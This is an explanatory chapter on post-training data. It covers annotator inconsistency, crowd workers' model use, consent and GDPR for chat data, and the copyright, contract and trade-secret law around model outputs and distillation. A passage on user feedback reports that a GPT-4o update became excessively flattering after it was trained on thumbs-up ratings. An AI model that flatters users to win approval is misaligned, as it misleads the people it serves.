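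Some of these gaps can't reflect anyone's values. One person scored the same exchange, in which a chatbot answers "Hello" with a greeting, at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 for harm in one wording and 0 in another. Across three pairs of prompts with the same meaning, 17 percent of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. The more consistent half of annotators rated content about 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards permissive judgements. The scale may explain part of this pattern, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. It is unknown whether removing these annotators would produce a better reward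 model.

### When disagreement is a real difference

People can also disagree because they want different things. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, one user may value a detailed answer that another finds too long, and a cautious answer may suit a safety-critical question but annoy people in casual conversation.

Standard preference training can turn such a difference into a rule for everyone. Suppose two thirds of users prefer long answers and one third prefer short ones, and each pair gets one label from a random user. Under the usual formula for preference probabilities, the reward model learns to give the long answer a lead of

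$$r_{\text{long}} - r_{\text{short}} = \ln\frac{2/3}{1/3} \approx 0.69$$

Training then favours long answers for all users, including those who wanted short ones. A reward model would learn an equally strong preference for long answers if everyone preferred them but clicked the wrong button a third of the time. The labels alone can't distinguish differing preferences from mistaken clicks.

To separate them, researchers need several judgements of each item and some information about who gave them. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) reports that very few public datasets offer several judgements per item. Its experiments used two, MultiPref and HelpSteer2-Disagreement, and only MultiPref identifies individual annotators. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most of the InstructGPT comparisons. This lack of data limits what researchers can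 learn about disagreement between groups. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and ideological traits explained little of people's inconsistency, but that doesn't show whether groups hold different views.

### Guidelines as policy

Annotators' judgments rarely reflect only their own taste, because the developer or vendor tells them what to look for. For the earlier question about the discounted rail ticket, one guideline might be "prefer answers that show the working" and another "prefer the shortest correct answer". Annotators could follow either one with perfect agreement, but the resulting models would behave in opposite ways. High agreement can therefore show that annotators understood the instructions without showing that users want the result.

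Labelling instructions can change which of two answers the same person prefers. For InstructGPT, OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when they labelled training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. In its 2022 project, Anthropic mostly let crowd workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

Loose instructions let whoever the vendor recruits decide what terms like "helpful" mean. One annotator may take it to mean informative, while another may take it to mean emotionally supportive or easy to act on. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that repeating questions won't reveal this problem, because each person can apply their own definition consistently. Researchers would have to ask annotators how they understood the term, or compare patterns of answers across groups. A detailed guideline reduces the ambiguity but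 gives its author more influence over whose preferences count.

### Annotators who use models

Some data collected from human workers is produced with language models. In 2023 Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to summarise medical abstracts. Using keystroke records and a classifier, they estimated that 33 to 46 percent of the workers had used a language model. The study was small and covered a task that models do easily.

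More recent evidence suggests the practice has persisted. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed model-written ones. This is the share of researchers who noticed the problem, not the share of answers affected. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60 percent had noticed such answers, which may mean that less experienced researchers miss cases. The paper also cites a 2025 study in which 34 percent of participants on Prolific, another such marketplace, admitted using models for open-ended questions.

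The researchers usually relied on an AI-like writing style or unusually fast work as a sign, and neither is proof. Most of those who found model-written answers excluded them, but about one in seven kept them without any special treatment. Warnings and blocks on copying and pasting can reduce model use without ending it. (Nine of the 155 respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.)

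These findings come from academic projects. Commercial vendors monitor workers more closely, which may discourage workers from using models, but time limits may encourage it. Keystroke records of the kind noyb objects to could help a vendor catch pasted text. They would be less useful for preference data, because a worker can ask a model which answer is better and then select it.

### Human labels or model labels

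The main argument for human labels is that people's judgments are closer than a model's to what other people want. Developers still pay far more for human labels than for model labels. The high rates for lawyers show that companies value expertise too, but lawyers often write answers and checklists, so their pay is weak evidence of what an ordinary preference label is worth. Contractors are only a rough substitute for users because they judge answers to other people's questions, under instructions and often with a time limit.

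Model labels are cheaper and more consistent than human labels. *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025) cites several studies in which models matched or beat crowd workers. However, most of those tasks involved assigning simple labels and didn't require complex judgement. Models also have their own biases, such as a preference for text they generated.

The value of combining human labels depends largely on whether annotators' errors cancel out. If each annotator is right 75 percent of the time and mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 84 percent of the time and a majority of nine 95 percent. This supports Lambert's view that noisy human labels can be better than consistent but biased model labels. But nine human labels can cost nine dollars or more, and they help less if people make the same mistakes. Ghafouri and colleagues found a link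 between inconsistency and permissive ratings, which suggests that some errors are biased in one direction. Undisclosed model use would further weaken the case for human labels, since annotators who consult the same model would share its bias.

Manning describes a common compromise in which models label most items and people handle the hard or high-stakes ones. The developer then needs a way to find the hard items. Disagreement between human annotators can help, but comparing a judge model's repeated answers may not, because the model may give the same wrong answer every time.

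## User conversations as training data: consent and privacy

People who use chat services also produce post-training data, often without realising it. Begeek's *Données personnelles* (2026), a French overview, reports that in September 2026 ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and xAI's Grok all used consumers' chats for training by default. James (2026), in *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*, adds Meta AI.

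A single chat can produce several kinds of training data. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and its help page describe how reviewers judge whether an answer was poor, inaccurate or harmful, and then suggest a better one. The reviewer's answer can serve as an instruction example, and the two answers together as a preference pair. A user who clicks thumbs up or thumbs down supplies a judgement directly.

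### What the companies' terms allow

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* and *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* set out the rules for ChatGPT. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) and *How long do you store my data?* are the main sources for Claude.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on consumer chats | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, while "Keep Activity" is on |
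| How to opt out | Data Controls, "Improve the model for everyone" | Privacy settings, "Help improve our AI models" | Turn off "Keep Activity" |
| Retention with training on | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Up to five years in training pipelines | 18 months by default; up to three years for chats that people have reviewed |
| Retention with training off | The same | 30-day retention period | 72 hours |
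| Business accounts | No training by default | Outside the consumer terms | Different terms may apply |
| Date of terms | 13 March 2026; undated help pages | 28 August 2025; undated help pages | 29 June and 10 August 2026 |

If a user who has opted out of training rates an answer, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation, according to a later, undated version of its page. When a user gives Google feedback, Google collects it along with up to 24 hours of the user's recent chats, including uploaded files.

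Even when users opt out, Anthropic may still train its safety models on chats that its safety software has flagged. Google's settings don't stop it from turning chats into anonymised data to improve its services. Gemini users who opt out of training by turning off Keep Activity also disconnect Google Workspace, the company's email and document service.

Anthropic used to train on consumers' chats only if they had explicitly agreed. In August 2025 it asked everyone on its Free, Pro and Max plans to choose. Existing users saw a pop-up, and after the deadline they had to choose to keep using Claude. According to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, Anthropic moved the effective date from 28 September to 8 October. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage in AI* (Wheeler, 2025) describes the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out, while Anthropic presented it as giving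 users a choice. Both descriptions have some basis. Users had to respond, but TechCrunch reported that the training switch in the pop-up was already on.

Meta's rules depend on where the user lives. In November 2024, it offered an opt-out only in Brazil and Europe, according to Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024). Fortune (2025) reported Meta's April 2025 announcement that it would train on Europeans' public posts and their chats with Meta AI from 27 May unless they opted out. Meta doesn't train on private messages unless someone in the conversation shares them with its AI, according to *Privacy Matters* (Clark, 2023), a company post that Meta amended in November 2025. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) notes that Facebook's privacy policy of December 2025 also covers what other people tell the AI about a user.

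### The Stanford study of privacy policies

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compares 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Stanford researchers started with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links. They also opened an account with each chatbot to find the policies and FAQs shown to users. They coded the documents by hand, using categories from California's consumer privacy law, parts of European law and practices specific to language models. A second researcher checked each person's coding.

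King and colleagues concluded that all six companies appear to train on consumer chats by default, once Anthropic's later change is included. The evidence for Amazon is thin. Its written policies didn't mention training on chats, so the researchers relied on a notice in the chatbot, and their summary table lists Amazon as "Not Specified". Business customers' chats were usually excluded from training by default, and the researchers call this difference a "two-tiered system".

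The study also found that four companies appeared to train on children's chats. Google did so only if teenagers opted in. For Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, the researchers inferred this from the lack of any stated exception for teenagers. Microsoft excluded under-18s from training, while Anthropic barred them from having accounts but didn't check ages. Since the study, OpenAI has begun letting parents control training on linked teen accounts, and Anthropic's policy of 8 July 2026 allows it to ask users to confirm their age.

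Only Microsoft listed the personal details that it removes before training, such as names, phone numbers and addresses. OpenAI says more generally that it reduces personal information in its training data. Anthropic says in an undated help page, *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, that it filters or obscures sensitive data. Neither company gives figures for how much of this data remains.

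A privacy policy states what a company reserves the right to do, which may be more than it actually does. A company could make every chat eligible for training and then select only a few. The study can't show how many chats enter a training set, or which ones.

### How European data protection law applies

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". It therefore still applies to a chat after the user's email address has been removed if the remaining text identifies someone.

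Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis to use personal data. In April 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop relying on its contract with users as the basis for training and to use either consent or "legitimate interests" instead. OpenAI also had to give non-users a way to object. In the Stanford study, every company that mentioned the GDPR relied on legitimate interests. Google uses this basis for training on text chats but asks for consent to use audio recordings.

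A company that relies on consent needs the user to take an active step, so a setting that is on by default doesn't count. The user can also withdraw consent at any time. A company can instead rely on legitimate interests, which lets it start using chats without asking. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, explained the conditions for this in Opinion 28/2024. The company must have a lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that people's rights don't outweigh it. That last condition depends partly on whether people would reasonably expect their chats to become training data.

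Article 21 of the GDPR gives people a right to object to the processing of their data for reasons related to their own situation. The company must then stop processing the data unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. The opt-out switches go further in one respect, because users don't have to give a reason.

Under the principle of purpose limitation, a company must state why it is collecting data and can't later use it for an incompatible purpose. Most companies therefore list model improvement among their original purposes, but King and colleagues argue that such broad wording is hard to reconcile with the principle. In 2025, Anthropic limited the reuse of earlier data by applying its new terms only to new chats and old ones that users resumed.

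Training on health information is harder to justify. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of health data, and data on matters such as religion and sexual orientation, unless a specific exception applies. Legitimate interests is not one of the exceptions, so a company would usually need explicit consent. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together without separating them, the prohibition applies if the collection contains even one sensitive item and no exception covers it. Applied strictly to chat logs, this ruling would make much current training unlawful unless filters caught every medical detail.

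The Higher Regional Court of Cologne was less strict. In May 2025, it refused to stop Meta from training on public posts, reasoning that the prohibition on using sensitive data about third parties takes effect only when the person concerned asks for the data to be removed. The ruling was preliminary and concerned public posts, so it may not apply to private chats. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed an exception for sensitive data that remains in training sets despite efforts to remove it, which suggests that the existing law doesn't clearly provide one.

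The rules for children also depend on the legal basis. If an online service relies on consent, a parent must give it for a child under 16, though EU countries can set a lower age, down to 13. A company relying on legitimate interests doesn't need a parent's consent, but it has to give the child's interests particular weight.

### Why deletion doesn't reach a trained model

Deleting a chat removes a stored file, but training has already changed the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers. In simplified form, each training step adjusts the weights $\theta$ to fit an example $x$:

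$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g(x_t, \theta_t)$$

Here $g$ is the direction of change that would increase the model's error fastest, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Deleting $x_t$ afterwards doesn't change the weights. The developer can't just reverse the step, because every later step depended on the weights it produced. To remove the chat's influence exactly, the developer would have to return to a version of the model saved before that step and repeat the rest of the training without the chat. Faster methods, known as machine unlearning, try to approximate this result, but it is hard to prove that they remove all of the chat's influence.

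A single chat usually has a tiny effect on the model. The main privacy risk is that the model memorises a distinctive passage and later reproduces it. This risk depends on how the developer uses the chat. In supervised fine-tuning, developers often train the model only on the answer, so it doesn't directly learn to reproduce a document the user pasted in. But if the answer repeats a diagnosis from the document, the model is still trained on that diagnosis. A preference label affects the model more indirectly, through the reward model.

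Anthropic's opt-out and OpenAI's deletion policy both have limits. According to Anthropic's undated help page *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, opting out keeps stored chats out of future training runs but not out of runs in progress or finished models. OpenAI promises to erase deleted chats within 30 days, except those it has already de-identified and separated from the user's account.

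According to the European Data Protection Board's opinion, regulators may order a company that used personal data unlawfully to erase a dataset or even a model. King and colleagues cite three cases in which the US Federal Trade Commission made companies delete both personal data and the algorithms they had built with it. None of those companies was a major developer of language models.

### A friend's medical letter

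Suppose Maria, who lives in Germany, pastes a letter from her friend Jonas's cardiologist into Claude and asks what it means. She has opted out of having her conversations used for training. The answer is helpful, and the next day she clicks thumbs up.

Jonas is the data subject for the diagnosis and Maria for her own questions. The letter may also contain personal data about the cardiologist. The GDPR exempts Maria's purely personal use of the letter, but the exemption doesn't extend to Anthropic.

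Maria's click made the letter available for training despite her opt-out. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, another undated help page, explains that the company stores the whole rated conversation for up to five years, unlinks it from the user's ID and may train on it. Unlinking protects Maria more than Jonas, whose name stays in the letter unless a filter removes it. Maria arguably consented to the use of her own words, if she understood that her click covered the whole conversation. She couldn't consent for Jonas, and even if he had asked her to have a chatbot explain the letter, that wouldn't have been explicit consent to training.

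Maria can delete the chat, and Anthropic will remove it from its storage systems within 30 days. But the rated copy has a separate five-year retention period, and Anthropic's help pages do not make clear whether deleting the chat also deletes that copy. Maria could ask the company to delete the rated copy.

Jonas could ask too, under Anthropic's separate, undated policy for people who don't use its services, which describes rights to access, deletion and objection. Anthropic promises to answer GDPR requests within a month, or up to three months in complex cases, but warns that these rights are limited. Jonas would first have to find out about the chat, and Anthropic would then have to locate a conversation that it had separated from Maria's account. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a company that can't identify someone in its data doesn't have to fulfil access or deletion requests unless the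 person provides information that lets it identify them. Jonas could provide the wording of the letter. If Anthropic found the copy before using it, it could keep the letter out of training altogether. If it had already trained on the letter, it could exclude it from later runs, but the existing models would stay as they were.

### Public chat collections and the case for real use

Researchers who don't run a popular chatbot can use public collections of chats. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains about a million conversations with OpenAI's models, from people who agreed to have their chats collected and published in exchange for free access. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations with 25 models, from visitors who had accepted the terms of use of Chatbot Arena or a related demonstration site. Both teams tried to remove personal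 information before publication.

*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah et al., 2024), an audit of WildChat, found that personally identifiable information remained in 48 percent of translation requests and 16 percent of code-editing requests. It also found conversations about sexual preferences and drug use, which a filter looking for names and phone numbers would miss. The people whom users wrote about may not have agreed to publication, although the users had.

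In its guide *Data Governance Resources for Foundation Models*, Ai2, the research institute that hosts WildChat, recommends redacting personal information and letting people request that their data be removed from a hosted dataset. Removing data there doesn't delete it from copies that others have already downloaded, or from datasets derived from them, such as the Tülu 3 mixture, which includes WildChat conversations.

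Developers argue that real chats expose problems that paid workers wouldn't think to invent. For example, a user might paste in a bad scan of a medical letter with half the sentences missing, where a worker might write a neat paragraph. Microsoft, in a passage quoted by King and colleagues, says that varied conversations help its models understand regional languages and cultural references. Anthropic says that chats help it detect scams and abuse without flagging harmless conversations. There is some public evidence that real chats help. When Lambert and colleagues removed WildChat from the Tülu 3 fine-tuning mixture, performance fell slightly on most skills, most noticeably in general chat.

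User feedback can also make a model worse. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. The company later said that a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed, because users sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

Privacy concerns arise partly from how much people reveal in conversations. King and colleagues note that someone asking for medical advice may disclose the cause of an illness as well as its name. Keeping chats for a long time gives hackers more to steal, and human review lets strangers read them. The study cites reporters who identified at least one person from chats that contractors had reviewed for Meta.

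WildChat shows that researchers can collect a million real conversations from people who agree first, which weakens the argument that companies need to train on chats by default. However, people who know that their chats will be published may avoid the sensitive subjects where testing a model matters most. A private service with an opt-in setting would be a better comparison. Anthropic had such a setting until 2025, but when it announced the change it didn't say how many users had opted in.

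## Who owns a model's outputs: contracts, copyright and trade secrets

A user who writes a long, original message to a chatbot owns the copyright in it. Ownership of the reply is less clear, because the company that runs the model, the customer who wrote the prompt and the authors whose works the model learned from could each claim some right to it. A company that wants to stop competitors from training on its model's answers could try copyright, contract, trade secret or computer-access law, but none of these is well suited to the purpose in the United States, where most of the disputes have arisen.

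### Copyright in the output

US copyright protects original expression by a human author. The leading case on AI is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, in which Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture with his computer system as its only author. A federal appeals court ruled against him in 2025, and the Supreme Court later declined to hear the case. *Stealing the mind of a machine* (Karim, 2026) points out that if nobody holds copyright in a model's answers, training on them can't infringe it.

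Thaler's case didn't decide what happens when a person contributes to the result. In its January 2025 report on copyrightability, which doesn't bind courts, the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone, even detailed ones, don't give a user enough control to be the author of the output. It also concluded that a person can still own the copyright in her own expression where it remains visible in the output, in her creative changes to the output, and in a creative selection or arrangement of outputs.

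Under this approach, someone who pastes in her essay and asks for better grammar keeps the copyright in whichever of her sentences remain. Someone who sends a model 50,000 arithmetic questions and saves the answers holds copyright in the questions at most, and many of those may be too short to protect. She could claim copyright in her selection of answers, but using a program to keep every correct answer involves no creative choice. Another developer could also take the answers without copying her arrangement.

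The model's developer has an even weaker claim, since it wrote neither the prompt nor the answer. It might argue that its training corpus is a protected compilation and that the outputs derive from it. The investment firm Variant's *License to Distill* rejects this argument because gathering whatever is available online is hardly a creative selection, and the outputs don't reveal what the developer selected. Copyright doesn't cover a model's way of answering either. Karim cites *Lotus v. Borland*, in which a court treated a program's menu commands as an unprotected method of operation. *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*, by Hulse, Newby and colleagues at the law firm Fenwick, adds that a student model can have a different architecture from its teacher, which makes copying harder to argue.

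### Contract

Developers therefore rely mainly on their terms of service. According to *distilling the arguments down*, OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using output to develop models that compete with OpenAI, and from getting around rate limits or protective measures. Anthropic's usage policy is broader. It forbids training any AI model on Claude's outputs without permission, and the commercial terms separately forbid building a competing product, according to *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (Cornelißen, 2026). The 2025 version of Google's Gemini API terms barred customers from using the service to develop competing models.

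*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025), the main study of these clauses, notes that several companies give users any rights in the output but forbid them to use it to compete with the company. A customer can therefore own an answer but not be allowed to train a competing model on it.

Breaking such a promise is an ordinary breach of contract, and US courts usually enforce terms that a user has clicked to accept. But Henderson and Lemley found that companies had only suspended accounts, and that no developer had yet sought damages or a court order under these terms.

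A suspension alone can be serious. In November 2026 an unconfirmed, anonymous post on Hacker News said that Anthropic had accused the poster's company of distilling Claude and given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. The poster said that the company trained no models, and suspected that its automated software tests had prompted the accusation. Cornelißen explains that such a mistake is plausible because regression tests, like distillation, involve sending many similar requests and saving the answers.

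A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, whereas a copyright owner can sue a stranger for copying. Someone who downloads a file of model answers from Hugging Face may never have accepted the terms of the company whose model generated them. The best-known authority on this point is *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996). Matthew Zeidenberg had bought a telephone directory on CD-ROM and put its listings online. The court held him to the licence that came with the disc, but said the licence wouldn't have bound someone who found the disc on the street.

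A developer could still sue an outsider for interfering with its contract. It would generally have to show that the outsider knew about the contract and induced the customer to break it. Paying a customer to collect the model's answers could qualify, but downloading a dataset that the customer has already published probably wouldn't.

### Can copyright law override the contract?

Even a customer who clicked "accept" may have a defence to a contract claim, because US contract law is state law and section 301 of the federal Copyright Act overrides state-law rights equivalent to copyright. Courts first ask whether the material is of a kind that copyright covers, and then whether the state-law claim adds anything to the rights copyright already gives, such as the right to control copying.

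Courts disagree about whether contract claims survive this test. In *ProCD*, the court held that a contract right differs from copyright because it binds only the parties. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), Genius, a lyrics website, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of the site's terms. Another appeals court held that a promise not to copy the lyrics was equivalent to copyright, so Genius couldn't enforce it. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a California judge rejected claims against a company that collected public posts from X, reasoning that X was trying to create a private copyright system for posts it didn't own.

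Henderson and Lemley think that clauses against using outputs to build competing models are especially vulnerable to this argument. Copyright law leaves model outputs largely free for anyone to use, so a company that forbids competitors to learn from them creates something close to ownership by contract. Henderson and Lemley consider bans on harmful uses somewhat easier to defend, but they would still prefer legislators to decide which uses of AI to restrict.

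A developer has two plausible replies. It can argue that the customer promised not to build a competing model, which is different from promising not to copy text. It can also argue that text without a human author isn't a "work of authorship," so section 301 doesn't apply to it. If a court accepted the second argument, the lack of copyright would help the developer enforce its contract. The outcome could depend on where the developer sues.

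### Trade secrets and computer access

Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A model's unpublished weights fit this description well, but its answers don't, because the company sends them to customers.

The main obstacle to a trade secret claim is that the law allows reverse engineering, which means working out how something was made by studying it. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), and the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act also allows it. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* sets out a theory that could avoid this obstacle. It treats everything the model has learned as the secret, which the company makes available only through controlled queries. On this theory, a distiller extracts something the owner chose not to release, unlike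 a buyer who takes a product apart.

The most helpful precedent for trade secret claims over mass distillation is *Compulife v. Newman* (2020). Compulife let the public request individual life insurance quotes online, and its competitors used a bot to collect millions of them. An appeals court held that taking so many could misappropriate the underlying database, even though anyone could look up a single quote. However, the bot copied entries from an existing database, while a student model only learns to approximate its teacher. IIPLA's *Policy Experts Urge Measured Response to Chinese AI Model Distillation Practices* reports the view that such claims are unlikely to succeed under current law.

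The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who took money to look up a licence plate hadn't violated the Act, because he was entitled to use that database, whatever his reason. By the same logic, a paying customer who trains a competing model breaks the contract but probably not the CFAA. According to IIPLA, that could change if the customer used a false identity or got around access controls.

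The Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, so it gives little protection to a developer whose model's answers aren't copyrighted.

### Copyright in the works the teacher learned from

Writers whose texts are used to train a model are in a stronger position, because they usually do have a copyright. A developer that copies their work needs permission or a defence, and the main US defence is fair use. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on its market. A "transformative" use, meaning one that adds something new or serves a different purpose, favours the defendant.

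On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied this test to AI training in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026). ROSS, a start-up, had built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. Its training data resembled the human-made post-training data that developers buy today. A contractor, LegalEase, and its subcontractor wrote about 25,000 memos. Each paired a legal question with four to six passages from court opinions, with each passage labelled "great", "good", "topical" or "irrelevant".

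The memo writers based thousands of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. The trial judge found that they had copied 2,243 headnotes so closely that no reasonable juror could find otherwise. The Third Circuit upheld the ruling that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use wasn't fair. ROSS didn't dispute on appeal that it was responsible for its contractors' copying, so the court didn't decide that point, but the case shows that a developer can be sued over copying by its data vendor.

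The court noted that ROSS's system was "not a generative AI". It only returned existing passages from judicial opinions, which are free of copyright. ROSS also advertised its product as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms switched. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, adds that headnotes are less creative than most of the works at issue in the suits against OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. A chatbot trained on novels writes new text and doesn't usually replace the novels, so a court could rule differently on it.

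Lawyers nevertheless expected parties in generative AI cases to test the ruling almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects to how the court handled merger, the doctrine that nobody can own the wording of an idea that can be expressed in only a few ways. Merger is an obvious argument against copyright in a one-sentence statement of a legal rule.

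Variant expects a distiller to argue that training a student model is a transformative use. But a chatbot trained on a competitor's answers to win over that competitor's customers has much in common with ROSS's product. The ROSS ruling would therefore help AI companies if they owned their models' outputs, but it is of little use to them as long as those outputs have no copyright to infringe.

### The Justice Department's statement for OpenAI

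Four weeks before the ROSS ruling, on 1 September, the US government took OpenAI's side in the New York lawsuits brought by The New York Times and others. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) argues that training language models on written works is fair use. Its reasoning depends on treating training and output as separate uses:

1. In training, a developer copies an article so that the model can learn statistical patterns from it. The department considers this highly transformative, because the article's own purpose is to inform or entertain readers.
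2. Training shows nothing to the public, so by itself it can't replace the article in the market.
3. If a model later reproduces the article in an answer, that is a different use, which courts should judge separately.

The department also rejects a theory from *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), in which the judge ruled for Meta but suggested that AI could harm authors by flooding the market with competing books, even if none of them copied a particular original. The department argues that only works substantially similar to the original count as substitutes. It argues that, under the *Kadrey* theory, Joan Didion would have owed Hemingway money every time she published, because she typed out his stories as a teenager to learn how his sentences worked.

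The US government's filing in support of OpenAI is only advice to the court, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026). The Times disputes that training is transformative. It also says the authors who lost in California hadn't shown that AI outputs competed with their work, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). ROSS drew the Third Circuit's attention to the filing, but Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* reports that Thomson Reuters denied that the filing supports ROSS's defence.

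The department's separation is harder to apply to model-generated data. Suppose a model reproduces a newspaper article in an answer and someone adds that answer to a public dataset. Anyone who downloads the dataset now has the article, and if another developer trains on it, the same words become training input again. The department's reasoning would favour the developer but wouldn't necessarily protect the person who published the dataset.

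### One dataset from prompt to product

Suppose Nadia, a teacher, pays for access to a company's model and generates 50,000 answers to school science questions for her lessons. She publishes them on Hugging Face under CC BY 4.0, a licence that lets anyone reuse the material if they give credit. A start-up downloads the file and trains a tutoring chatbot that competes with the company's own. One answer repeats a page from a textbook almost word for word.

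| Step | Possible lawsuit | Claim | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia generates the answers | Company against Nadia | Breach of contract | Using answers in lessons doesn't train a competing model |
| | Textbook author against company | Copyright | Training may be fair use, though the copied page is harder to defend |
| Nadia publishes the file | Company against Nadia | Breach of contract | The terms may restrict training without forbidding publication; copyright law may override them |
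| | Textbook author against Nadia | Copyright | Nadia could try to argue fair use |
| The start-up trains on the file | Company against start-up | Interference with contract | The start-up didn't induce Nadia to do anything |
| | Nadia against start-up, if it gives no credit | Breach of licence | She may own no rights in the answers |
| | Textbook author against start-up | Copyright | Training may be fair use |

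Nadia's CC BY 4.0 licence gives the start-up no right to use the textbook page, because she has no rights in it herself. The licence also disclaims any promise that the material is free of other people's claims, so if the textbook's author sued, the start-up would have little chance of recovering its costs from her. Nadia couldn't escape liability by saying she hadn't recognised the page, because US copyright law doesn't require intent.

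The company's contract was with Nadia, but the start-up trained the competing model. Trade secret law doesn't help much, because the answers are public and the start-up never accessed the company's computers. The textbook author, by contrast, can sue anyone who copies the page, no matter how many people have passed the file along.

The company would have a stronger position if the start-up had paid Nadia to generate the answers, because it could argue that the start-up had induced a breach. It would also have a stronger position if the start-up had its own account and had therefore accepted the terms itself. Even then, OpenAI's consumer terms have defined "Output" as what a user receives in response to her own input, which arguably excludes answers that Nadia generated.

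### The same dataset in Europe and China

EU copyright law also requires a human author's own intellectual creation, so the company would face a similar obstacle. The EU has a separate right for databases, but the EU's Court of Justice held in *British Horseracing Board v William Hill* (2004) that this right protects investment in collecting existing data rather than in creating new data. The right is therefore a poor fit for model-written answers, which are new data.

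EU law is more favorable to the company's contract with Nadia. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the same court held that the EU's database rules don't stop the owner of an unprotected database from limiting its use by contract. A European customer would therefore find it harder to argue that the lack of copyright makes the company's terms unenforceable. The start-up still wouldn't be a party to those terms. The textbook author could also reserve her rights against commercial text mining in advance, an option US law doesn't provide in that form.

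Chinese courts have been more willing to recognise copyright in AI outputs. In 2023, the Beijing Internet Court held that a man owned the copyright in an AI-generated picture because he had chosen and adjusted the prompts and settings. On that reasoning, Nadia might own some of the answers and could then enforce her licence against the start-up. But the case concerned a single image, so it is weak support for a claim to 50,000 answers generated in bulk. The company could turn to China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, which since October 2025 has specifically prohibited businesses from obtaining competitors' data through fraud or by getting around technical protections.

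### Is it inconsistent to defend one kind of training and condemn the other?

About a week after the Justice Department defended OpenAI, US security agencies condemned Chinese companies for distilling American models. *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* (Klaassen, 2026) argues that the government is inconsistent when it calls American companies' training on the world's writing fair use but calls training on American models' outputs an attack. Vincent's *live by the free content for training* had already described a tension between treating training data as free for anyone to use and restricting the use of outputs.

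The Justice Department's own arguments make the charge stronger. A student model also learns statistical patterns from text, and its training shows nothing to the public. Karim compares distillation to a student taking careful notes at a professor's lectures and later building a course from them. The analogy is close to the department's story about Didion and Hemingway. The department also warned that expensive licences would leave AI development to the largest companies. A ban on training competing models could have the same effect, and a competitor can't necessarily pay to have it lifted.

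The best reply is that the objection concerns how companies obtain the outputs. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) calls distillation a legitimate and widely used method, but accuses the distillers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, breaking Anthropic's terms and evading its regional restrictions. Fair use is a defence to copyright infringement, but it doesn't excuse fraud or breach of contract. The judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) made a similar distinction, finding that training on books was fair use but refusing to excuse Anthropic's collection of pirated copies.

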